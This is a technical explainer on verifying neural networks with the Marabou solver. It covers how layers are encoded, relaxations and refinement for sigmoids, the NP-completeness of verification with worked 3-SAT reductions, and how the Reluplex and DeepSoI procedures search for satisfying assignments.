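Many kinds of layer compute only weighted sums. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over an image and computes one weighted sum at each position. A 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 28 × 28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, which gives 676 linear equations with nine weights each. The 676 ReLUs that usually follow make verification difficult. Average pooling replaces each block of numbers with its mean, so a 2 × 2 block gives one equation with four weights of ¼. Max pooling takes the largest number instead and needs a maximum constraint with four cases.

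Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's value using a mean and a variance. During training these come from the current batch of examples, but afterwards they are constants. As Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, the layer then computes γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, where only x varies. This multiplies x by one constant and adds another, so the layer can be merged into the weights and bias of the layer before it and adds no variables to the encoding.

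A residual connection adds the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one, which puts one more term into each equation. Elboher and colleagues use such connections to encode networks in which some biases are intervals rather than single numbers. The intervals account for the error introduced when they merge similar neurons to get a smaller network. If a bias can be anything from 0.1 to 0.2, the user can replace the neuron's equation with two inequalities, one for each end of the interval. Alternatively, the user can add an input variable p with 0.1 ≤ p ≤ 0.2 and connect it directly to the neuron with weight 1.

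Graph neural networks, such as the job scheduler Decima, pass information along the edges of a graph. When the graph is fixed, summing the messages from a node's neighbours is also linear. ONNX files represent such networks poorly, and Wu and colleagues report that users instead encoded Decima by hand through the Python interface. Marabou then recovered a layered structure with residual connections from the constraints alone.

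In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Marabou's developers list feed-forward, convolutional, residual and graph networks as supported. The *ONNX Example* page in Marabou's documentation loads a convolutional network with max pooling from a file. In early 2024, the Marabou repository's issue list included two faults in the code that reads these files. One was a crash on a convolutional layer, and the other was a max-pooling file that the C++ and Python readers treated differently.

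### Conv-Reluplex

*Conv-Reluplex* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) also addresses convolutional networks. It builds on Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, which the paper describes as unable to verify such networks directly. The framework leaves the convolution out of the query. It runs an image through the convolution and pooling layers, then uses Reluplex to search for a small change to the resulting numbers, called features, that alters the label. If Reluplex finds one, the framework works backwards from the changed features to an image.

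Working backwards through a convolution followed by a ReLU needs no search, because the target features already determine each ReLU's phase. A positive feature gives a linear equation over the pixels, and a zero feature gives the inequality "weighted sum ≤ 0". The framework solves these as a linear program with every pixel between 0 and 1. If the program has no solution, the framework discards the altered features as spurious.

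For a handwritten 6, Reluplex proved that changing each feature by up to 0.2 does not alter the label. With changes of up to 0.3, the network could label it a 5, and with changes of up to 0.5, also an 8. These limits apply to features rather than pixels, so the proof covers another image only if each of its features is within 0.2 of the original's. A tiny change to the image might move its features outside that range, and an image recovered from changed features may differ greatly from the original.

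The step that reverses max pooling is also inexact. It lowers every value that exceeds the target and leaves the others unchanged. If the block contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the target is 7, nothing changes and the maximum stays at 6. The recovered image therefore has to go through the network again to confirm that it is misclassified.

The recovered images were useful for training. The original network misclassified all of them, and after retraining on similar images it classified 99.65% correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. But *Conv-Reluplex* adds no new kind of constraint. Marabou can already encode the convolution in the query and reason about pixels directly, which gives a stronger guarantee.

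### Quantised networks

Phones and embedded chips often run quantised networks, which compute with small integers instead of floating-point numbers. A real number r becomes the integer q = Round(r/s + z), where the scale s and the zero point z are constants. The expression s·(q − z) then approximates r. With s = 0.1 and z = 10, the number 0.73 becomes Round(17.3) = 17, which represents 0.7.

Huang and colleagues describe what a quantised layer computes in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library:

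1. a weighted sum of the integer inputs, rescaled by constants
2. Round, which gives an integer
3. Clip, to the range that the integer type can hold, such as 0 to 255 for eight bits
4. the maximum of the result and the zero point, which plays the role of the ReLU

The first step is linear, and Marabou 2.0 has constraints for the other three. Steps 3 and 4 can share one Clip constraint because both limit the value from below. PyTorch cannot save such networks as standard ONNX files, so the user must enter the constraints through the Python interface. The inputs are also integers, so the input property's bounds need the same rounding.

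Huang and colleagues first looked for counterexamples with a gradient-based method, then used Marabou to compute bounds on every neuron. They passed the remaining queries to an integer linear programming solver instead of relying on Marabou's search. To compute the bounds, they rewrote Clip as two ReLUs, since good approximations of the ReLU already existed. Their system handled networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could, and in some cases ran up to 100 times faster than the integer solver alone.

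### Where exact search ends

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. No finite set of linear pieces reproduces either curve. Marabou accepts both, along with softmax and products of two variables, but it cannot split them into cases that are exactly linear. The table shows what Wu and colleagues report in their 2024 system paper. A proof here is a record of an UNSAT result that a separate program can check.

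| Constraint types | Exact search | Linear approximation | Refinement | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, disjunction | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Round, clip | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh | no | yes | yes | no |
| Softmax, product of two variables | no | yes | no | no |

Marabou can also pass a query to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. The Gurobi encoding, too, is exact only for piecewise-linear functions.

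### Sigmoid and tanh

A relaxation replaces the curve with linear bounds. Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between −2 and 2. The curve runs from about 0.12 to 0.88, and two lines of slope 0.105, one through each end point, enclose it. If the query has no solution under these bounds, it has none with the curve either, so the UNSAT answer is valid. But at x = 0 the bounds allow any output from about 0.33 to 0.67, while the true value is 0.5. The solver may therefore return an assignment in which this neuron has input 0 and output 0.6. An assignment that satisfies the relaxation but violates the real network is called a *spurious counterexample*.

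For a ReLU, the next step would be to split on its phase. A sigmoid has no phases, and cutting its range into many short pieces everywhere would multiply the cases. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* proposes refining the approximation only around the spurious counterexample. The method is a form of *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), an older technique from software verification, and runs in a loop:

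1. Replace each sigmoid with linear limits.
2. Let Marabou solve the resulting query. If it is UNSAT, the property holds.
3. Otherwise, compare the solution with the true sigmoids. If it agrees with them, it is a real counterexample.
4. If it does not, tighten the limits so that they exclude this solution, and return to step 2.

In the example, an upper limit that bends at zero would exclude the output 0.6. To the left of zero the sigmoid curves upwards, so the straight line from (−2, 0.12) to (0, 0.5) lies above it. To the right it curves downwards, so its tangent at zero, 0.5 + x/4, lies above it. Together these lines allow an output of at most 0.5 at x = 0. Each bent limit adds a piecewise-linear constraint with two cases, so the method adds one only where it is needed to rule out a spurious counterexample. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes a theorem that the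 refinement step is sound, so tightening never removes a true behaviour of the network.

The method suits the image generators that model rain or slanted handwriting, since these often have sigmoids only in their output layer. But each round may rule out one spurious solution and leave others nearby, so the loop is not guaranteed to end, and the user may get no verdict. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists "inconclusive" as a third possible result, caused by a timeout or by non-linear activation functions. The paper's networks had one layer of ten ReLUs, and Marabou's results for them were always conclusive.

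### Softmax, products and transformers

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by dividing e to the power of each score by the sum of all these powers. It preserves the order of the scores. A user who only wants to know which class scores highest can therefore delete softmax from the last layer of a classifier and compare the scores directly, but softmax inside a network cannot be removed this way.

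Multiplying two variables poses a similar problem because, unlike multiplying a variable by a fixed weight, it is not linear. If u and v both lie between 0 and 1, their product w satisfies w ≤ u, w ≤ v, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ u + v − 1. At u = v = 0.5, these limits allow any w from 0 to 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Marabou 2.0 has no refinement loop for softmax or products, so it cannot exclude a spurious solution the way it does for a sigmoid.

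Both operations are central to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer's attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each position in the text, all as weighted sums of the layer's inputs. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, applies softmax to the scores, and multiplies the resulting weights by the values. For example, if the only input is x, the query is x and the key is 2x, then the score is 2x², which is not piecewise linear. Transformers also usually contain layer normalisation, which divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input, so it is not linear, unlike batch normalisation after training. Wu and colleagues list no constraint type for layer normalisation.

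Marabou can still prove properties of networks with attention-like parts when the approximation is tight enough, and its UNSAT answers remain valid, but it is no longer complete. In a ReLU network, the approximation becomes exact once every phase is fixed, so the search must end in a proof or a counterexample. With softmax or products, the solver can fix every ReLU phase and still have a solution that may not be a real counterexample.

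Shmuel and Katz ran 36 robustness queries about one handwritten digit on a small network with ReLUs, products and softmax. Standard Marabou solved 10, and their extension, which adds linear limits on a few neurons jointly, solved 29. When they added joint limits for nearly all neurons, Marabou solved all 36, but the average time per solved query rose from 54 seconds to 6,485. On another small network, with leaky ReLUs and sigmoids, standard Marabou solved 18 of 36 queries and the extension solved 27.

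This work from May 2026 tightens the approximations but does not change which constraint types exact search can handle. The file format can also be an obstacle. In February 2024 a user asked for the ONNX reader to support pairwise multiplication of variables in "Mul" nodes, and the request was still open in the repository's issue list that spring.

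## Why the problem is NP-complete

The NP-completeness of verification is strong evidence that no complete method is fast on every network.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's length. It is in NP if every yes-instance has a *certificate*, which is extra information of polynomial length that lets a program confirm the answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

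It is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with piecewise-linear activations has an input that satisfies a given linear input property and whose output satisfies a given linear output property, when all constants are rational. Katz and colleagues stated this for ReLU networks in 2017. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) saw no reason to doubt the claim, but they found and repaired mistakes in both halves of the proof.

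### Membership in NP

For a ReLU network, the certificate is a list with one bit per ReLU, which says whether it is active or inactive. Fixing these phases leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the linear program has a solution, that solution is a satisfying input. Conversely, any satisfying input puts each ReLU into some phase, and the list of those phases is a certificate. For query A, the list "active, inactive" is a certificate. The certificate for an ACAS Xu query is only 300 bits long, but it is hard to find.

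Sälzer and Lange later extended the argument to all piecewise-linear activations, using a certificate that specifies which linear piece each neuron is on. The argument also covers properties that contain "or", because the certificate can specify which alternative holds.

These certificates confirm only SAT answers. An UNSAT answer means that every one of the 2ⁿ lists fails, and no one knows a polynomial-length certificate for that. Proving a safety claim is therefore a *coNP-complete* problem, the complement of an NP-complete one. If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers also believe, some true safety claims have no short proof of any kind.

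### The gap in the 2017 argument

According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues used a more obvious certificate, the satisfying input itself. Running it through the network takes time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of digits in the input, but the 2017 proof doesn't limit the number of digits. An input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, and even a rational number may be too long to write down in polynomial time.

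By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. This applies to any query whose phases are fixed, so every SAT query has a satisfying input of polynomial length. Sälzer and Lange derive the missing limit on input length in this way, which makes the 2017 certificate valid. The extended journal version of the Reluplex paper still lacked this step. The limit depends on the constraints being linear. If queries could contain products of variables, a chain of forty squarings starting at 1/2 would force a value with about a trillion binary digits.

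### The reduction from 3-SAT

A problem is NP-hard if a known NP-hard problem, here 3-SAT, can be translated into it in polynomial time. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or", such as (X1 or X2 or not X3). The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

The translation builds a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It consists of small subnetworks, called gadgets:

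- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x1, x2, x3) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)
- and(x1, …, xm) = x1 + … + xm

If all three inputs of the "or" gadget are 0, its output is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The "and" gadget adds the m clause outputs, and the output property requires the sum to be m. If the inputs could only be 0 or 1, the query would be SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

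But the inputs are real numbers, and the translation fails when they take fractional values. If every input is 1/2, each "or" gadget receives three values of 1/2, because negating 1/2 gives 1/2. Their sum is 1.5, so the gadget outputs 1, and every formula appears satisfiable, including contradictory ones. The input property cannot exclude 1/2, because linear constraints that allow both 0 and 1 also allow their midpoint.

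The 2017 proof therefore adds another gadget for each input, with a small constant ε:

- bool(x) = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

The output property requires bool(x) to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to force x to within ε of 0 or 1, but for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 satisfies it. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs receive −0.4, so the gadget outputs 0, which the property allows. The translated query is therefore SAT for every formula, and the reduction does not prove NP-hardness.

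The repaired gadget is:

- bool(x) = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

The output property requires the gadget's output to equal 0. The two ReLUs add up to |x − 1/2|, the distance from x to 1/2, so the output is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0.5 the output is −0.5, which violates the property. Apart from the constant −1/2, this is the old gadget with ε = 1/2. The old version accepted small values of the ReLU sum, but the sum is largest at 0 and 1, so the repaired version requires the largest value instead. Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget slightly differently in their journal version.

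### One clause in a single hidden layer

The reduction also works with one hidden layer and one output. Instead of checking each gadget separately, the network adds up the distances |xi − 1/2| and subtracts a penalty for each false clause. For the single clause (X1 or X2 or not X3), the output is:

- y = |x1 − 1/2| + |x2 − 1/2| + |x3 − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − (1 − x3))

The input property is 0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 for each input, and the output property is y = 3/2. Each of the three distances uses two ReLUs and the clause uses one, so the network has seven.

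| x1, x2, x3 | Sum of distances | Penalty | y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | passes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | fails because the clause is false |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | fails because the inputs are not 0 or 1 |
| 1, 0, 0.9 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | fails because x3 is not 0 or 1 |

No distance can exceed 1/2, and the penalty can only lower the output, so the network reaches 3/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and the clause is true. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network needs 2n + m ReLUs, and its output must equal n/2. A verifier that could answer all such queries in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

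### Restrictions that do not help

One hidden layer and one output are therefore already enough for NP-hardness. Sälzer and Lange show that several other simplifications do not help either:

- The network may contain only ReLUs in its hidden layers. A neuron without an activation function can be replaced by two ReLUs, since s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).
- Each neuron may have at most two inputs with non-zero weights.
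- The weights and biases may take only three values, −c, 0 and d, for any positive rational numbers c and d.

A small input region doesn't help in the worst case either. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether the nodes of a graph with positive or negative edge weights can be divided into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The paper constructs a network that has one input per node and computes the sum of wᵢⱼ·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the total weight between the groups. The paper also proves that the network has a positive output somewhere only if such a division exists.

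This network has no biases, so halving its input halves its output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding suitable biases can shift the function so that any other point takes the place of the origin. The problem therefore stays hard for every input region that contains a ball, however small, such as the box in a local robustness query.

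These instances are rather artificial. The inputs at which a ReLU changes phase form a flat surface in the input space, and here all the surfaces pass through the same point. In a trained network, most of them would probably not cross a small enough box around an image, so most ReLUs would have a fixed phase within the box.

### Restrictions that help

Without non-linear activations, the network is a linear function and the query is a single linear program. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that verification is then in P. However, the paper shows that even for these linear networks, some questions about changes to the weights are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

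Limiting the number of ReLUs to a constant k also makes the problem polynomial, because there are at most 2ᵏ linear programs to solve, and 2ᵏ is constant too. Only ReLUs that can change phase within the input region count towards k, so a network with thousands of ReLUs may be easy to verify if only ten of them can do so. This is one reason verifiers devote so much computation to tight bounds.

Another easy case is a network whose output never falls when any input rises. Its largest output over a box occurs where every input is at its upper limit, so running the network once at that point is enough to check whether the output can reach a given threshold.

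### Few inputs

The reductions above need more inputs for larger formulas. Networks with few inputs are easier, because most combinations of phases cannot occur, like the one in the empty row of the example network's table. With one input, n ReLUs in the first hidden layer change phase at no more than n points. These divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, far fewer than the 2ⁿ conceivable combinations.

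In a d-dimensional input space, n flat surfaces create on the order of nᵈ regions. Each further layer can cut every existing region into about nᵈ pieces, so a network with h hidden layers of n neurons has at most on the order of nʰᵈ regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that lists the regions and solves linear programs on each. It runs in polynomial time if d and h are constant.

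An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each. Fifty hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers give at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. This is far below 2³⁰⁰, the number of on/off patterns for 300 ReLUs, but still far too many to check one by one.

A better algorithm might have a running time such as 2ᵈ·n³, where d affects only the first factor and the exponent of n is fixed. Problems with such algorithms are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. The 2024 paper gave one for the related problem of deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two inputs to the same output, but left verification open. The 2025 paper showed that, under standard assumptions, verification is not fixed-parameter tractable in d, even with one hidden layer.

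The proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours and asks for k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another. The best known algorithms for this problem take time that grows roughly as a power of the number of nodes, with an exponent proportional to k. The network has only one input per colour, and the value of that input says which node has been chosen:

1. Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. For example, two red nodes might get 1 and 2, and two blue nodes 4 and 8. The possible red-blue sums are then 5, 6, 9 and 10, and each identifies one pair.
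2. For each colour, three ReLUs per node produce a narrow tent of height 1 at the node's number. The tents reward an input for choosing a node.
3. For each edge, three more ReLUs produce a tent where the two inputs add up to that edge's sum. These tents reward connected pairs.

The output is the sum of all the tents. It reaches k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required nodes, and otherwise stays at least 1 below that. Since the number of inputs equals the number of colours, a much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would also solve the graph problem much faster. This would contradict the *exponential time hypothesis*, a widely used assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time. If the hypothesis holds, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d for a fixed number of layers. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the exponent can be reduced by a constant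 factor, for instance by improving nᵈ to the square root of nᵈ.

Without a limit on depth, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. The first layers can extract the input's digits, so the number 407 encodes three separate choices, 4, 0 and 7. Later layers then check whether these choices satisfy the formula.

### What hardness implies for trained networks

Unless P = NP, every complete verifier, including Marabou and any successor, takes more than polynomial time on some family of queries, however it chooses its case splits. But this result concerns the hardest queries as networks grow, so it can't be used to predict how long a particular query will take. The proofs also use networks built to encode logic puzzles rather than networks trained on data. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers for other NP-complete problems often perform reasonably well in practice, and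 in their experiments Reluplex could ignore many of the ReLUs.

Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness, such as having one positive and one negative weight. This means only that the class of networks meeting those conditions contains hard members, which may or may not include a given trained network.

The gap between theory and practice may exist because hard instances depend on exact coincidences in the weights, which training would rarely produce. Similarly, the simplex algorithm can be very slow on specially constructed linear programs, but small random changes to their numbers make it fast on average. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests whether the same is true of verification. An adversary chooses a network, and random noise then changes every weight and bias.

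The adversary's network again encodes a 3-SAT formula, with four ReLUs per clause. Its largest output is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses an assignment can leave false. If an unsatisfiable formula could have u = 1, a little noise in thousands of weights might hide its difference from a satisfiable one. Soltanalian therefore uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. Their largest outputs differ by at least m/30, so the difference grows with the network as fast as the total effect of the noise.

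If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005), the noise leaves the answer unchanged with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on average over the noise for every starting network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which most researchers consider very unlikely. So exact coincidences in the weights are not the only source of hardness. However, an adversary still chooses the starting networks, and Soltanalian says the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

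No one has found a property that explains which trained networks are easy to verify. Froese and colleagues show that small weights and few connections per neuron are not enough to make verification easy, even with one hidden layer. A network with few linear regions that are easy to list would be easy to verify, but they say it is unclear which natural assumption would guarantee this, or whether networks trained on real data would satisfy it. They suggest using training methods or special architectures that guarantee efficient verification.

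## Searching for an assignment within one case

No known method avoids an exponential number of cases on every query, so it matters a lot how far a solver gets before it splits. At each point in its search, Marabou has a subquery in which it has fixed the phases of some ReLUs and left the rest open. At the start, all are open. Marabou looks for an *assignment*, meaning a value for every variable, that satisfies the subquery's linear constraints and all the ReLUs. If it finds one, the whole query is SAT and the search ends, however many ReLUs are still open.

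Marabou has had two procedures for this step. The original one, Reluplex, repairs violated ReLUs one at a time. Its replacement, DeepSoI, measures the total violation and tries to reduce it to zero. Both depend on the simplex method.

### The simplex method

Katz and colleagues use a form of simplex that is common in SMT solvers. Each linear constraint becomes an equation that defines a new variable, together with bounds on that variable. For example, b2 = x − 0.5 becomes a2 = b2 − x, where both bounds of a2 are −0.5. Query A, which asks whether the example network can output 0.4 or more, then has three equations:

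- a1 = b1 − x, with a1 fixed at 0
- a2 = b2 − x, with a2 fixed at −0.5
- a3 = y − f1 + 2·f2, with a3 fixed at 0

(The encoding described earlier used a1 and a2 differently, for f1 − b1 and f2 − b2.) The other bounds are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 0.4, f1 ≥ 0 and f2 ≥ 0, while b1 and b2 are unbounded.

This list of equations is the *tableau*. The variables on the left-hand sides are *basic*, and those on the right are *non-basic*. Once the non-basic variables have values, the equations determine the basic ones. The solver starts with every variable at zero, which satisfies all three equations because none has a constant term, but may break some bounds. Here y is too low, at 0 instead of at least 0.4, and a2 is too high, at 0 instead of −0.5.

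From then on, simplex keeps the equations true and moves the variables into their bounds. It has two operations:

- An *update* changes the value of one non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- A *pivot* swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one. The solver solves one equation for the non-basic variable and substitutes the result into the others. Pivoting a1 with x, for instance, turns a1 = b1 − x into x = b1 − a1. No value changes, and the new equations have the same solutions as the old ones.

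If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, the solver updates it directly. A basic variable has to become non-basic first, so the solver pivots it with a variable from its own equation and then updates it. The variable chosen for the pivot must be able to move, within its own bounds, in the direction that corrects the basic variable. To lower a3 = y − f1 + 2·f2, for example, the solver can choose y or f2 if it is above its lower bound, or f1 if it is below its upper bound.

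If no partner has room, the linear constraints contradict each other and simplex stops with a *failure*. This happens in query B, which requires y ≥ 0.6, once the solver fixes the first ReLU as inactive and so sets f1 ≤ 0. Raising y to 0.6 also raises a3 to 0.6, but a3 must be 0. Since y and f2 are now at their lower bounds and f1 is at its upper bound, nothing can bring a3 down, so this case is UNSAT.

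When the search fails, no values within the bounds can satisfy the equation, regardless of which values the solver tried. Because pivots never change the set of solutions, the failure proves that the case has no solution.

Simplex often has several variables it could adjust, and some sequences of choices make it repeat the same steps forever. Long-known rules prevent this. Bland's rule, for example, always picks the eligible variable that comes first in a fixed order. Even without such loops, a query about a large network can take millions of pivots, according to Katz and colleagues, so they use fast floating-point arithmetic and accept some rounding error.

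When simplex minimises a quantity, as it does in DeepSoI, it walks along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Hirsch asked in the early days of linear programming whether n − d edges always suffice to connect two corners, where n is the number of facets and d the dimension. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5%, and mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in n and d would suffice. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that none does, a result Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. Therefore, no rule for choosing pivots can guarantee a number of steps polynomial in n and d.

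The obstacle is moving along edges, not linear programming itself. OpenAI also found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which takes a number of arithmetic steps polynomial in n and d however many digits the coefficients have. Neither result changes much for a verifier, since simplex is usually fast in practice.

### Reluplex: repairing one ReLU at a time

Simplex alone would accept any assignment that satisfies the linear constraints, including one with b1 = 0 and f1 = 0.4, which no ReLU produces. Reluplex allows such violations for a while and then repairs them. As *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) puts the order of priorities, the linear constraints come first, even if satisfying them breaks some ReLUs. When all the bounds hold, Reluplex picks one violated ReLU and changes one of its two variables:

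- If b is non-basic, Reluplex can set b to the value of f.
- If f is non-basic, Reluplex can set f to max(0, b).
- If both are basic, it first has to pivot one of them.

With b = −3 and f = 2, for example, the solver can either raise b to 2 or lower f to 0. The repair may push other variables out of their bounds, so simplex runs again. It continues from the repaired assignment because returning to zero would lose the repair. Albarghouthi's textbook version of the algorithm includes this detail.

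On query A, this finds a solution in five steps. The table follows the 2017 form of the procedure and leaves out Marabou's preprocessing.

| Step | x | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | y | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Set y to 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2. Pivot a3 with f1, set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
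| 3. Pivot a2 with b2, set a2 to −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4. Repair the first ReLU: set b1 to 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5. Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Steps 1 to 3 are ordinary simplex. In step 2 the solver has no choice of partner for a3, since y and f2 are both at their lower bounds and only f1 can move. After step 3 every variable is within its bounds, and the tableau is:

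- a1 = b1 − x
- b2 = x + a2
- f1 = y + 2·f2 − a3

The second ReLU holds because ReLU(−0.5) = 0, but the first is violated because b1 = 0 and f1 = 0.4. Since b1 is non-basic, step 4 sets it to 0.4. This repairs the ReLU but breaks the equation b1 = x, so a1 becomes 0.4. Step 5 restores the equation by moving x to 0.4, which raises b2 to −0.1. Since b2 is still negative, the second ReLU still holds. All the constraints are now satisfied, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.4, without having had to fix the phase of either ReLU.

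### When repairs go wrong

The trace depends on two fortunate choices. In step 4, the solver could have lowered f1 to 0 instead of raising b1. Since f1 is basic, it would first have to pivot f1 with, say, y. Lowering f1 to 0 then also lowers y to 0, below its bound of 0.4. Only f1 can be adjusted to bring y back up, so simplex raises f1 to 0.4 again, returning the solver to where it was after step 3. It could repeat this loop forever. In step 5, it could have pivoted a1 with b1 instead of x, which would have undone the repair in the same way.

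On query B, better choices don't help. The same five steps, with 0.6 in place of 0.4, end at x = 0.6. Now b2 = 0.1 but f2 = 0, so the second ReLU is violated, and the repairs begin to chase each other:

1. Setting f2 to 0.1 raises f1 to 0.8, because f1 = y + 2·f2 − a3.
2. To match, the solver sets b1 to 0.8. This raises x to 0.8 and b2 to 0.3.
3. Setting f2 to 0.3 raises f1 to 1.2.
4. Setting b1 to 1.2 raises x to 1.2, which is above its limit of 1.

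Simplex then brings x and b1 back to 1, which violates the first ReLU again. No repair can succeed, because query B has no solution. Simplex cannot report a failure either, because the linear constraints alone have solutions, such as x = 0, f1 = 0.6 and f2 = 0.

Reluplex escapes such loops by counting the repairs for each ReLU, including the pivots that make a repair possible, and splitting on a ReLU when its count reaches a threshold. The 2017 implementation uses a threshold of five, which Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The aim is to split only on the troublesome ReLUs and fix the others through repairs alone.

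The counter also guarantees that the procedure ends. With a pivoting rule such as Bland's, each run of simplex takes finitely many steps. Between splits, each open ReLU can be repaired only a fixed number of times, and if the network has n ReLUs, any branch of the search tree contains at most n splits. Once every phase is fixed, simplex alone decides the remaining linear program.

For this to work, a split has to enforce the whole phase, which is b ≥ 0 and f = b in the active case, and b ≤ 0 and f = 0 in the inactive case. The rule as printed in the 2017 paper adds only the conditions on b. In the loop on query A, b1 stays at 0, which satisfies both of them, so the loop could continue after the split. Marabou's case splits also include the conditions on f, through the changes of bounds described earlier.

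Reluplex's answers are sound, at least in exact arithmetic. It reports SAT only after checking every bound and every ReLU. For UNSAT, Katz and colleagues argue by contradiction. Suppose a solution exists. Pivots and updates don't remove it, and at each split it lies in at least one of the two cases, so some leaf of the search tree contains it. Simplex cannot fail at that leaf, because a failure would prove that the leaf has no solution.

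How much the repairs help has to be measured by experiment. Katz and colleagues tested solvers on eight simple satisfiable queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex solved all eight, Gurobi solved three, and none of the four general SMT solvers solved more than two. Gurobi was quick on the queries where it could avoid case splits and timed out on all the others.

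### A cost for violated ReLUs

Reluplex repairs one ReLU at a time without accounting for the effect on everything else, which causes the loops. The alternative is to minimise a single number that measures how far an assignment is from satisfying all the ReLUs.

Linear programming has long had such a number for bounds, the *sum of infeasibilities*, which adds up how far each variable is outside its bounds. It is zero exactly when all the bounds hold. At the start of the trace of query A, y is 0.4 too low and a2 is 0.5 too high, so the sum is 0.9. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to activation functions in a procedure called DeepSoI.

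DeepSoI keeps all the linear constraints satisfied throughout. These include a relaxation of each open ReLU, usually the *triangle relaxation*, which consists of f ≥ 0, f ≥ b and an upper limit on f that depends on the bounds of b. In the example network, b1 lies between −1 and 1 and b2 between −1.5 and 0.5, and the upper limits work out as f1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f2 ≤ (x + 1)/4. (The next section derives them.)

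The cost of a ReLU is:

- min(f − b, f)

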